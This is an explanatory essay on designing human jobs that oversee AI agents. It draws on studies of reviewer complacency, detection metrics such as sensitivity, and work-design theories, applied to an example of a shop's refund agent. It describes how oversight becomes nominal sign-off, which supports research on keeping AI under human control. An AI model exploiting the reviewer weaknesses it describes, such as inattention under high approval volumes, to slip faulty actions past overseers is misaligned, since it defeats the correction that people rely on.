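# Designing human oversight roles that people can perform well over time

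## What an oversight role is, and how review turns into sign-off

An oversight role is a job, or part of one, in which a person monitors the actions or outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and can correct or stop them. The idea comes from older kinds of automation, in which pilots supervise autopilots and operators supervise power plants. It now also applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human input. An agent may rewrite a program, pay a refund or issue a prescription, and organisations often assign a person to oversee such actions.

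Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, and they judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. These people are typically experts in the work itself, such as physicians, or specialists trained to spot AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025).

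An organisation can fill an oversight role and still get nothing from it if sign-off is nominal, meaning that the reviewer approves work without doing the examination that the approval certifies. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly distinguishes substantive oversight from a symbolic gesture, and calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Substantive and nominal oversight are hard to tell apart from a distance because both produce a long list of approvals.

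### A working day

Software developers were among the first people to oversee agents daily. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, most at one large technology company. Together, their accounts give a fairly concrete picture of a working day.

Oversight begins before any agent runs. The developer edits a file of standing instructions for the agent and adds to a list of things it must never delete. The developer and agent then draft a plan together, and the developer divides the job into pieces small enough to test one by one. While the agent works, the developer mostly does something else, but may get a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse a single action before it runs. Few of the 17 developers followed the agent's reasoning as it worked.

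The heavier work comes afterwards, when the developer opens a display of the changed lines, looks at the key files first, finds a fault and asks the agent to fix it. The fix may have changed other parts of the code, so the review starts again. Standards differ a good deal among developers. One developer working on a large shared system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

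By 2026 one person could oversee several such jobs at once. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes one agent fixing a bug while others built a feature, changed the website and helped with marketing. For a time, a coloured dot in each thread's title showed whether a change was ready for his decision, the agent needed his input, or the work was stuck. Smith (2026), in *The nature of my job has completely changed*, is less cheerful, describing a job of writing requirements, answering questions and reading so much output that four hours feel like six. Reviewing has become most of the job in both accounts, though neither shows how many faults the writer catches.

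### Why the question concerns months

Almost anyone can review one change carefully when rested, but it is hard to review the two-thousandth as carefully when the previous few hundred were fine.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without checking it. One had examined the system's work closely at first and stopped later: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others kept prompting and approving but checked only whether the final result worked. Some noticed the lapse only when something visibly failed, such as a citation to a nonexistent article. Twelve people's recollections cannot establish how common this drift is, but reviewers do have an incentive to stop checking, because every check takes time and is useful only when the item is faulty. If one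 item in 50 is faulty, a reviewer has better than a one-in-three chance of seeing 50 sound items in a row. Someone who stops checking during that stretch saves time with no bad consequences. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right.

Reviewers can also lose skill over months. One of the 12 felt that generating all code with AI was making their own coding "rusty". A reviewer who no longer does the work loses some of the practice needed to judge it, and the loss won't be visible in any single decision.

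### Gates and switches

Writers on AI governance speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", often without clearly distinguishing the two. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace these spatial terms with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output takes effect, the person is a necessary step in the process, which Baum and Laux call a constitutive contribution, or a gate. If the system carries on regardless, the person is outside the process and can only correct it, like a switch.

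Gates and switches sit on neighbouring steps of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those steps. Permission prompts and other mandatory sign-offs are gates, however routine, while a person watching a dashboard of warehouse robots acts as a switch.

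The distinction matters for job design because people fail differently in the two positions. An inattentive person at a gate still has to click, so they approve items without reviewing them and the log fills with approvals. If the person watching a dashboard stops paying attention, they do nothing, which is also what an attentive person does when nothing needs intervention.

Corrective oversight can happen at different times:

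- **In real time (synchronous).** The person can intervene before an output takes effect. Elapsed time is not the test. A team that checks a day's outputs in one batch and then releases them still belongs here.
- **After the fact (asynchronous).** The person reads logs or samples once the outputs have taken effect, and the correction improves the system's later behaviour.
- **In advance (anticipatory).** The person sets limits before the system runs and revises them in the light of what it does. The developer's list of forbidden deletions is a small example.

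A medical pilot in the US state of Utah moves people through several of these positions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that an AI from the company Nolla Health may issue first prescriptions for acne. A physician acts as a gate for the first 100, approving each one. Physicians review the next 400 decisions afterwards, and then check only a weekly sample. Throughout, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments that somebody set in advance. On paper a physician supervises all three stages, but in the last stage the physician never sees most prescriptions.

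Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective position. On their account, a person who must click "approve" every time, and does so without judgment, is a component of the process rather than an overseer. The physician who reads the 57th prescription properly holds both roles, and Baum and Laux see a hazard in this combination because running a process can compromise the critical distance needed to check it. They suggest adding an independent person further back who looks at overall patterns. The wider term "oversight role", which covers gates as well as switches, is more useful for studying jobs because one job can combine several kinds of oversight. The developers described by Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, set limits, steer the agent and review its changes.

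### Four conditions, and how a job can remove them

Effective oversight requires more than putting a person at the right point in a process. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a person needs four things to do that: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

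Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A clerk who checks the refunds an AI agent proposes at an online shop loses this power if the shop pays every refund immediately and a rejection only opens a ticket that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that does not work.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to tell when to act and what to do. A reviewer lacks it when the screen shows the refund amount and the agent's one-line summary but not the customer's order history, or when a quota leaves ten seconds per refund. Showing the system's verdict first can also weaken it, because the reviewer then tends to notice whatever agrees with that verdict.

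Self-control here means the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Suppose the shop's clerk handles only refunds for eight hours a day, and nearly all of them are fine. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar job, monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, that is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off. They attribute this failure mainly to the job, not to the watcher's character.

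Last, the clerk has to want to reduce the risk. A bonus for refunds cleared per hour weakens that motivation, as does a form the clerk must complete for every rejection but not for approvals. Sterz and colleagues single out this kind of reporting duty. Having to explain oneself can make people more attentive, but they may let a wrong output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it.

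Each condition is necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. A well-informed, alert and willing clerk stops no refunds if the clerk's rejections have no effect. The first three conditions are also those Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. If the shop's design removes one of them, the clerk is not morally responsible for the bad refund, even if the shop's procedures assign responsibility to the clerk. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people are held responsible without having the agency to prevent harm.

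The four conditions, however, come from argument rather than from measurements of reviewers at work. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because that depends on the setting. An employer also can't tell from the definition alone whether a clerk who meets all four conditions in January will still meet them in June.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

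Measuring review requires several quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 actions that an agent proposes, 20 of them harmful, and each rejects 30. One rejects at random, while the other examines every action and catches 15 of the harmful ones.

| | Rejects at random (average) | Examines each action |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful actions caught, of 20 | 0.6 | 15 |
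| Sound actions rejected, of 980 | 29.4 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 3% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | about 2.8 |

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are faulty, here 2%. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The random reviewer's 0.6 is 2% of 30 rejections, and this reviewer would catch nothing in slightly more than half of such batches.

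A detection rate means little by itself. Someone who rejects all 1,000 actions catches every harmful one and brings the work to a halt. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". Sensitivity corrects for this. It expresses how well a reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, apart from how readily the reviewer rejects, and the usual formula is

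d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the careful reviewer, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.015) is about −2.16, so d′ is about 2.8. The random reviewer rejects harmful and sound actions equally often, the two terms cancel, and d′ is zero.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Besides sensitivity, the theory has a second quantity, the criterion, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes as an evidence threshold, meaning how much evidence a person wants before acting. Distinguishing the two helps diagnose problems with review. If the refund clerk cannot see the order history, sensitivity should fall. If the clerk has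 to fill in a form for every rejection, the more likely effect is a higher threshold, which a better screen would not fix.

Both reviewers approve 97% of what they see, so an organisation cannot use the approval rate, the easiest figure to get from its logs, to distinguish review from sign-off. High approval rates in the records of real products are compatible with either. The share of correct decisions is hardly more useful, because the careful reviewer and a third person who approves everything unread are both right 980 times out of 1,000.

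Prevalence also changes what the work feels like. If it falls to 2 harmful actions in 1,000 and the careful reviewer's two rates stay the same, the reviewer will catch 1.5 harmful actions on average and wrongly reject about 15 sound ones, so roughly ten in eleven rejections will be mistakes. Colleagues will mostly hear from the reviewer when nothing is wrong, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before.

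Computing any of these figures except the approval rate requires knowing which items were faulty. An organisation can learn this from later outcomes or from seeded errors, which are known faults it places among real items to measure a reviewer's attention.

### Work design and the evidence about it

Work design is the content and organisation of a job: which tasks it includes and how many, who decides how and when to do them, what the person learns about the results, and whom they work with. An employer can change all of these without changing the AI system or the person. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that poor work design burdens the people overseeing and is also itself a way for oversight to fail.

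Testing that claim over months takes several kinds of evidence, because each has gaps. Theories of work predict which features of a job should matter and why, but they mostly predate AI agents. In laboratory studies, experimenters plant the faults, so they can measure detection rates and causes, though a session seldom lasts long enough for boredom or loss of skill to build up. Usage records cover a large amount of real work over long periods, but usually no one knows which approvals were mistakes.

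Surveys and interviews can reveal why people act as they do, but they are weakest at detecting lapses that people don't notice, and Dissanayake and colleagues found several of those. Field trials that change real jobs give the most direct evidence, but the available trials concern older kinds of automation. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant. That was long enough to see the work change, but the group was too small for statistical tests. Case reports can prove that a kind of failure happens and show how it came about, but they can't show how often it happens.

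Regulators face the same trade-off, which Langer, Lazar and Baum describe in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* as one between simple checklists, which may not work, and empirical testing, which takes far more resources. A checklist can show that the refund clerk exists and has a reject button, but someone has to count the bad refunds the clerk catches and misses to learn how well the review works.

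## Theory: job demands, control and resources

Heavy work wears some people out more than others, and the demand-control model attributes much of the difference to how much control they have over the way they work. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, developed the model partly to explain why executives and assembly-line workers in an American survey could both have stressful jobs yet differ in how satisfied they were. Karasek's explanation was that executives have more say over how they meet the demands on them.

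### Demands and control

Demands in this model are psychological: having to work fast and hard, having too much to do in the time available, and facing conflicting requests. Control, which Karasek also calls decision latitude, combines two things that usually occur together. *Demand/Control Model* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, calls them task authority (a say over the details of one's work) and skill discretion (a say over which skills one uses).

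Autonomy, the more common word, means a say over how, when and in what order one works. It differs from power over the AI system. A reviewer whose every rejection stops a payment has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but she has almost no autonomy if software picks the next item, sets a time limit and offers two buttons. An auditor who plans her own week but whose findings nobody reads has autonomy but little causal power. Autonomy also differs from making many decisions, since someone who rules on 400 actions a day may have no say over the conditions in which she does so.

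Crossing the two dimensions gives four types of job, shown here with occupations that the ILO Encyclopaedia assigns to each.

| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Low control** | Passive: billing clerks, janitors | High-strain: assemblers, inspectors, waiters |
| **High control** | Low-strain: repairers, foresters | Active: physicians, judges, engineers |

Karasek drew two predictions from this grid. The first, the strain hypothesis, is that exhaustion, anxiety and depression are worst where demands are high and control is low. Demands make a person tense and ready to act, and the tension remains if the job allows no suitable action.

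The active-learning hypothesis concerns the other diagonal. When people meet a new difficulty and are free to choose a response, they try one and, if it works, remember it for next time. Jobs high in both demands and control therefore build competence, provided the demands are not overwhelming. Passive jobs give people little to respond to and few choices. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes the predicted result as "negative learning", a gradual loss of skills people already had.

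Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States. He estimated that 17% of American men in the tenth of jobs with the least strain, by his measure, had symptoms of depression, compared with 43% in the tenth with the most. The equivalent estimates for exhaustion in Sweden were 20% and 49%. Men in passive jobs were unusually dissatisfied, but passive jobs had no marked link with these symptoms.

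### Does control cancel demands?

A regression equation makes the strain hypothesis more exact:

strain = b₀ + b₁ × demands + b₂ × control + b₃ × (demands × control) + error

b₁ is positive if demands raise strain, and b₂ is negative if control lowers it. The dispute is over b₃. If b₃ is zero, the two effects add up. If it is negative, control also weakens the effect of demands, which psychologists call buffering.

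The table applies invented values (b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.3 and b₂ = −0.2) to jobs one standard deviation above or below average on each dimension. Everything is measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Job type | Demands | Control | Strain if effects add (b₃ = 0) | Strain with buffering (b₃ = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-strain | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Active | +1 | +1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
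| Passive | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Low-strain | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

In the additive column, moving someone from low to high control lowers strain by 0.4 whether or not the job is demanding. With buffering, the same change lowers strain by 0.6 in a demanding job and by 0.2 in an undemanding one. An employer who believed in strong buffering might give reviewers more control over their work rather than shorten their approval queue.

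There is little evidence that control buffers the effect of demands on strain. *Ten years on* (Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 83 studies and found very weak evidence of buffering overall, although demands and control almost always had additive effects on general well-being when samples were large enough. *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu, 2021) reanalysed data from 77 samples with more than 141,500 people. Demands and control each had a weak to moderate relation to strain, but their product almost never had a meaningful relation to it.

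This is a weaker objection to Karasek's theory than it might seem, because he preferred a "relative excess" form, in which strain is the amount by which demands exceed control. This equation is additive, with b₁ and b₂ equal in size and opposite in sign, and he admitted that data often cannot distinguish it from any other additive model. He also rejected one common version of the product term because it predicts a dip in strain for passive jobs, as in the last column above.

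His practical advice still holds too, since more control goes with less strain at any workload. But autonomy doesn't replace a limit on volume. A reviewer with an unmanageable queue is probably better off with control over how they work than without it, but they still have more cases than they can handle.

Häusser and colleagues found a pattern in the exceptions. Buffering seems to depend on whether the control and the demand concern the same aspect of work. If so, a reviewer under time pressure would gain more from being able to postpone an item than to rearrange the screen.

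### Resources and the two paths

Control is only one of the things that can make a hard job bearable. In 2001, Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues included others in the job demands-resources model, which classifies any feature of a job as a demand or a resource. *Job Demands–Resources Theory* (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, 2023) defines demands as aspects of work that require sustained effort and therefore strain people physically or mentally. Resources help people reach goals, cope with demands or learn. Autonomy is a resource in this model, as are feedback, support from colleagues and variety.

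Job demands and job resources affect people through separate processes. Persistent demands use up energy and lead to exhaustion and ill health. Resources satisfy psychological needs and lead to engagement, a state of energy, dedication and absorption in the work. Engagement improves performance. A job can therefore exhaust people, fail to engage them, or both. For example, cutting a reviewer's caseload may relieve exhaustion, but the reviewer may still see no point in the work.

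The model also includes two interactions between demands and resources. First, any resource, not only control, should buffer the effect of demands on strain. Second, resources such as feedback and autonomy should motivate people most when the work is demanding, which is called the "boost" effect. *Beyond the Demand-Control Model* (2010) reports that, of 16 combinations of demands and resources tested for this second effect, 15 were significant for enjoyment of the task and 13 for commitment to the organisation. Interactions may be easier to find for motivation than for strain, though this is a single study.

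Later versions also divide demands by how people experience them. Challenging demands, such as complex work, take effort but offer some gain or growth. Hindering demands, such as bureaucracy and contradictory instructions, only obstruct the work. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues found that hindrances were more strongly related to strain. For a reviewer, a subtle case is a challenge, while having to fill in a form for every rejection is a hindrance. Workload is harder to classify. Bakker and colleagues list it as a challenge, which fits a busy day better than a backlog that never shrinks.

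### What follow-up studies add

Most of this research relies on questionnaires, and a questionnaire given only once cannot show whether hard jobs exhaust people or exhausted people find their jobs hard. Studies that survey the same people more than once suggest both happen. Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle combined 48 such studies, covering 26,319 people, in *Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout*. Stressors had a small effect on later burnout, and burnout had a larger effect on later stressors. *The job demands-resources model* (2019), a meta-analysis of 74 longitudinal studies, likewise found that models with influence in both directions fitted best, though it rated only 29 of the studies as high quality.

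The published associations are larger, but they don't show how much would change if an employer redesigned the job. In *Work Engagement* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 119,420 people, engagement correlated at 0.37 with job resources and at 0.45 with resources for development. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in engagement between people. *Do job demands and resources generalize across academic career stages?* gives standardised coefficients for researchers. Burnout was higher by 0.17 standard deviations among juniors and 0.24 among seniors for each standard deviation of additional demands. The coefficients for resources and engagement were 0.46 for juniors and 0.47 for seniors. Given the reverse effect that Guthier and colleagues found, the gain from redesigning a job could be considerably smaller than these figures.

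Bakker and colleagues describe the reverse effect, a loss cycle in which strained people concentrate less well, make more mistakes and so create new demands for themselves. For example, a tired clerk who approves a bad refund may have to handle a complaint about it a week later. If the cycle is real, a review job is easier to fix in its first month than after the reviewers are worn out.

### Three oversight jobs in the models

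The online shop with the refund agent could give an employee any of three jobs, and the models make different predictions for each.

In one version, the agent pays refunds by itself, and the employee watches a dashboard and can freeze payments. Because the agent is reliable, the employee rarely has anything to do. Demands would score low on Karasek's questions about pace and volume, and control is also low because the employee can only wait for something to happen. This is a passive job, so under Karasek's model the employee should lose skill. The shop could test this by giving watchers and people who still process refunds by hand the same mixture of sound and faulty refunds, once at the start and once after six months. The watchers' ability to tell faulty refunds from sound ones should fall relative to the comparison group's, while their exhaustion stays near average, so a shop that relied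 on a stress survey would miss the problem.

Another reading comes from the job demands-resources model, in which sustained mental effort is a demand. Staying alert in front of an uneventful screen may take a good deal of that effort. If it does, the watcher has a real demand and almost no resources, and exhaustion should rise. Measuring exhaustion as well as skill would help to tell the two accounts apart.

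Now suppose the agent needs approval for every refund, more requests arrive than the clerk can read, and the software decides their order. Demands are high and control is low, so this is a high-strain job, like the inspectors' in the ILO Encyclopaedia's grid. It is also short of resources, because the clerk seldom hears whether an approval was right. Exhaustion should rise with the length of the queue. To test whether control buffers that effect, the shop could randomly assign clerks to long or short queues, and let half of each group choose the order of items and set difficult ones aside. This freedom should lower exhaustion much more in the long-queue group if control buffers demands, but by about the same amount in both groups if the effects simply add.

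In the remaining version, the employee receives only a few disputed or suspicious refunds a day. She can call the customer, look up the order history, block the payment and change the agent's limits. High demands and high control make the job active. Her sensitivity on unfamiliar hard cases should improve over the months, with no more than average strain. If the shop kept the same cases but made her refer every decision to a manager, her improvement should slow and her exhaustion rise. Under the boost hypothesis, learning how her cases turned out should raise her engagement more than it would for the person watching the dashboard.

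The optimistic prediction for the active job may be wrong. The ILO Encyclopaedia acknowledges that the demand-control model fails for top executives, whose main demand is making decisions. An investigator's job is similar in this respect. Theories of mental workload also predict that extra decisions will overload people. The ILO Encyclopaedia says most field evidence contradicts this, but that laboratory tests can produce such overload.

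Direct evidence on learning alongside AI is limited. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Employees' learning behavior in the context of AI collaboration*, surveyed employees of organisations that use AI. Employees with higher job demands or more control were more confident in their abilities, and more confident employees reported more learning. Working with AI strengthened the link between demands and confidence. These results fit the active-learning hypothesis, but the study relied on employees' own reports of their learning and did not test their skill.

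### AI as a demand or a resource

*Human-Centered AI Implementation from a Job Demands-Resources Perspective* (Demerouti, 2026) applies the model to AI. Demerouti argues that whether AI becomes a demand or a resource depends on design and implementation. AI can relieve people of repetitive tasks and give them more chances to learn. It can also bring uncertainty about its reliability, unclear compliance rules and the work of verifying its output.

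Demerouti lists verification among the new demands on workers, but treats human oversight as a condition that can improve AI's effect on work. Both can be true for different people. A loan officer may be glad that someone checks the scoring system, but checking it is more work for the reviewer. Demerouti also recommends job crafting, in which employees adjust their own tasks and seek out support. Reviewers have little room to do this when their software fixes the order, pace and options of their work.

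*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of what happens when technology takes control away from workers. The analysis, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, starts from the principle that people should keep control over AI at work, which European employers and unions have adopted in a joint agreement. It then uses a 2019 telephone survey in which interviewers asked more than 8,000 German employees how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next step in their work.

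Employees who received more instructions reported less control and more repetition, whether the instructions came from production machines or from information and communication technology (ICT). The standardised coefficients for repetition were 0.19 for machines and 0.18 for ICT. Instructions from machines were also associated with more physical exhaustion (0.10) and feeling drained (0.07), but instructions from ICT had no significant association with any of the three burnout questions. Niehaus and colleagues suggest that people who work with ICT may start with more control, so losing some of it does not bring them to a critical level.

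The survey relies on self-reports and cannot establish causes, and most of the systems were not AI. It is still relevant to approval queues, because software that presents the next item also instructs the worker on the next step. Niehaus and colleagues criticize the theories themselves for describing whole jobs, even though automation changes particular tasks. For example, if a job is half investigation and half clicking through a queue, its average level of control would look moderate but would not describe either half.

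### Strain is not detection

The main objection to using either model here is that both were built to explain how people feel and whether they are motivated, while oversight exists to catch faults. The gap is clearest in the low-strain job, where a reviewer has few demands and plenty of freedom. This reviewer should be comfortable, but the demand-control model does not rule out that they approve everything unread. The models also do not specify what an exhausted reviewer will do. The reviewer could save effort by approving without looking, which lowers the detection rate, or by rejecting anything that seems doubtful, which raises it.

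Some evidence connects strain with mistakes. Bakker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 203 samples that linked hazards at work to burnout, and burnout to adverse events such as errors. They also cite reviews that link burnout among doctors and nurses to medical errors. These findings make it plausible that high-strain review jobs are bad for safety. But a nurse who gives the wrong dose makes the error herself, whereas a reviewer has to notice errors made by another person or a machine. Much of this research also relies on self-reported mistakes.

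A convincing answer would need a trial that measures both well-being and error detection. An employer would randomly assign reviewers to jobs that differ in demands and control, keep them there for several months, and plant the same errors in the work each person reviews. The researchers would track reviewers' sensitivity to errors, their threshold for rejecting work, their exhaustion and their engagement. If redesign improved sensitivity, mainly among people whose exhaustion fell or whose engagement rose, the result would support using the models to design oversight roles. If well-being improved but detection did not, the redesign would benefit staff but would not solve the safety problem.

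Such a trial would have to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors on average could, by chance, catch between about 11 and 19 of 20 seeded errors, so one person's score is a poor measure of their ability. Seeding many more errors in each person's work would give a more reliable estimate, but it would also make errors more common and so change the job being studied.

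## Theory: action regulation and the complete task

Two jobs can score the same on demands and control in Karasek's model and still involve quite different work. Action regulation theory distinguishes them in more detail by dividing work into steps and identifying which ones the worker does. Winfried Hacker, Walter Volpert and other German psychologists developed the theory, and Michael Frese and Dieter Zapf set it out in English in 1994. Checking is one of the steps, so the theory links job design more directly than Karasek's model does to the faults a reviewer catches.

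### The steps of an action

The theory treats work as action towards a goal. Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design*, list the phases of this action as goal development, planning and orientation, execution with monitoring, and feedback. A clerk at the online shop who handles a complaint about a late parcel by hand goes through all of them. She sets a goal of compensating the customer if the parcel was late. She looks up the order and the tracking record to orient herself, plans what to do, and does it while watching for anything unexpected. When the payment goes through and the customer replies, she can compare the result with her goal.

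Windlinger, in *Action Regulation Theory*, traces this cycle to a loop that psychologists described in 1960. A person compares the situation with what it should be, acts if the two differ, and repeats this until they match. In Volpert's version, the person develops a series of steps from a goal, works through them, and uses feedback to see whether any gap remains. If one does, the person repeats or adapts the steps, or changes the goal. Small loops sit inside larger ones. For example, confirming the delay has its own goal and steps, so if the tracking page is down, the clerk can phone the courier without rethinking the whole case.

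On this account, checking means comparing a result with a goal. Someone who doesn't know the goal can only check whether the result looks normal.

The theory also distinguishes three levels at which people regulate their actions. At the sensorimotor level, movements run automatically, as in riding a bicycle. At the middle level, people adapt well-practised patterns to the situation, as in cycling a familiar route to work. At the intellectual level, they handle situations for which they have no ready pattern, such as finding their way in an unknown town. Windlinger describes regulation at this level as laborious, always conscious and limited to one thing at a time.

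Routine is useful because a clerk who recognises ordinary complaints at a glance can give more thought to unusual ones. But if 300 near-identical requests never require the intellectual level of regulation, clicking "approve" can become an automatic movement.

### Complete tasks, obstacles and overload

A task is sequentially complete when the worker is responsible for every phase, with a say over the goal and the plan as well as the execution. It is hierarchically complete when it requires all three levels of regulation. Röttgen and colleagues describe complete tasks as the theory's gold standard for work design. Fitting the same part to car after car is incomplete in both senses. They contrast this with a group of Volvo plants where, until the 1990s, semi-autonomous teams helped plan their own production. In *Regulation Requirements and Regulation Barriers*, Resch, Volpert and colleagues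 (1983) call fragmented work "partialized action" and argue that it demands too little for workers to build a complete structure of action.

Working conditions can also disrupt an action. Regulation obstacles make a goal harder or impossible to reach, and Windlinger divides them into interruptions and difficulties. A permission prompt interrupts a developer who is busy with something else, while a screen without the order history makes it needlessly hard for the refund clerk to get information. Overtaxing means that the work can proceed, but at a speed or intensity that a person can't sustain. A quota of ten seconds per refund would overtax a clerk, as would eight hours of unbroken concentration. The theory also includes regulation uncertainty, for example when the agent's summary lists a parcel as late but the courier's record shows it on time.

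Resch and colleagues argue that barriers force people into risky or stressful strategies. The clerk can search for the order history every time and fall behind, which is stressful, or approve refunds without looking, which is risky. Windlinger writes that people under strain put more effort into the goals they consider important and neglect others, which is a reason to expect the risky strategy. Röttgen and colleagues similarly describe workers who concentrate on whatever the monitoring software records. If the shop counts cleared refunds but not the ones approved wrongly, the clerk will probably concentrate on clearing refunds.

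### Two review jobs, phase by phase

Suppose a storm delays parcels from one of the shop's two warehouses on Monday, and the shop has told its agent to refund the delivery charge on late parcels. The agent plans to refund all 300 of Monday's orders, although only 60 came from the delayed warehouse. A clerk who approves actions one at a time sees 300 requests, each with a real order number and the correct delivery charge, so the 240 wrong refunds look as valid as the rest.

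The table compares this clerk with a reviewer who sets the agent's limits, reviews its plan and sees the outcome.

| Phase | Approves each refund | Sets limits, reviews the plan, sees the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The shop sets it, and the clerk sees only a request | Decides who is owed compensation and caps the amount |
| Orientation | The agent gathers the facts and selects what to display | Looks up orders, tracking and warehouse records |
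| Plan | The agent makes it, and the clerk never sees it | Reads it and can change it before any payment |
| Execution | The agent pays after the clerk clicks | The agent pays within the limits |
| Feedback | The screen confirms the click | Learns which payments were wrong and revises the limits |

The only part of checking left to the clerk is comparing one request with a general idea of what a proper refund looks like. That cannot reveal Monday's mistake, because it is in the rule that produced the requests. She could find it by looking up the warehouse for each order, but she would first have to know that the warehouse mattered, and the agent did the orientation that would have taught her this. Customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom complain, so she may not find out afterwards either. Röttgen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in warehouses where a handheld scanner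 shows workers only the next item to fetch, so they cannot look ahead.

The other reviewer could catch the mistake by reading one line of the plan. She would be worse placed if the plan were right and the agent paid one customer €40 instead of €4, since nothing in the plan would reveal it. She would then depend on the cap or on the report of outcomes, so reviewing plans is a poor substitute for the clerk's checks unless she has those as well. (How often people in practice reject plans compared with single actions is a matter for usage records.)

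Strictly speaking, her task is incomplete too, because the agent carries out the plan. She could handle a few refunds by hand each week, which would give her some of that work back and might help preserve her skill. Her job is also harder than the clerk's. Röttgen and colleagues note that complete tasks involve more goals that affect one another, which people can find satisfying or overwhelming. The shop therefore could not expect her to meet the clerk's quota while also doing the planning.

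### Dividing work between people and machines

Action regulation theory also underlies much of KOMPASS, a Swiss method for deciding what to automate. *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* (Grote, Waefler and colleagues, 2002) contrasts KOMPASS with three common approaches. A company may give each task to whichever is cheaper, person or machine; automate everything it can and leave people the rest; or give each task to whichever performs it better. None of these approaches aims to create a meaningful job, and under the first two, the resulting job is largely accidental. Approving an agent's actions is often left to people in this way.

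Giving each task to the person or machine that does it better has another flaw, according to Grote and colleagues. If a machine controls a process because people cannot control it well enough, people may also be unable to supervise the machine in real time. This is a serious problem for a power grid, but less so where checking is easier than doing or can wait. For example, a clerk who could never pay 10,000 refunds an hour can still compare a sample of them with the order records the next morning.

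KOMPASS starts instead from what people and machines can achieve together, and has criteria at three levels. The criteria for the interaction between person and machine are process transparency, decision authority, flexibility and "dynamic coupling". *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing* (Černetič and Blatnik, 2005) explains dynamic coupling as being able to choose when, where, how and with how much attention to do a step. The refund clerk has almost none of this freedom, because the agent cannot proceed until she clicks, and then the next request appears.

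The criteria for an individual job include completeness, planning, variety and opportunities to learn. In the work system as a whole, people should be able to deal with a disturbance at its source. For example, the reviewer with the fuller job can change the rule that produces a certain kind of faulty refund, while the clerk can only keep rejecting those refunds. This principle goes back to studies of British coal mines, where managers had replaced small, versatile groups with specialised shifts after introducing new machinery. They had paid the old groups for all the coal hauled, but paid the specialised shifts only for their own part of the work. Productivity suffered, mainly because workers lacked the competence and motivation to coordinate when a problem affected several tasks.

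Černetič and Blatnik used KOMPASS to assess a delivery system that handled about 90 requests a day at a Slovenian maker of electricity meters. For each criterion, they multiplied a weight of 0 to 2 by a rating of 1 to 5. They concluded that a more flexible division of work between people and machines offered the most room for improvement. The method can therefore produce a specific recommendation, but the final ratings came from an interview with the system's developers and maintenance staff, and the study did not test whether better scores are associated with fewer mistakes.

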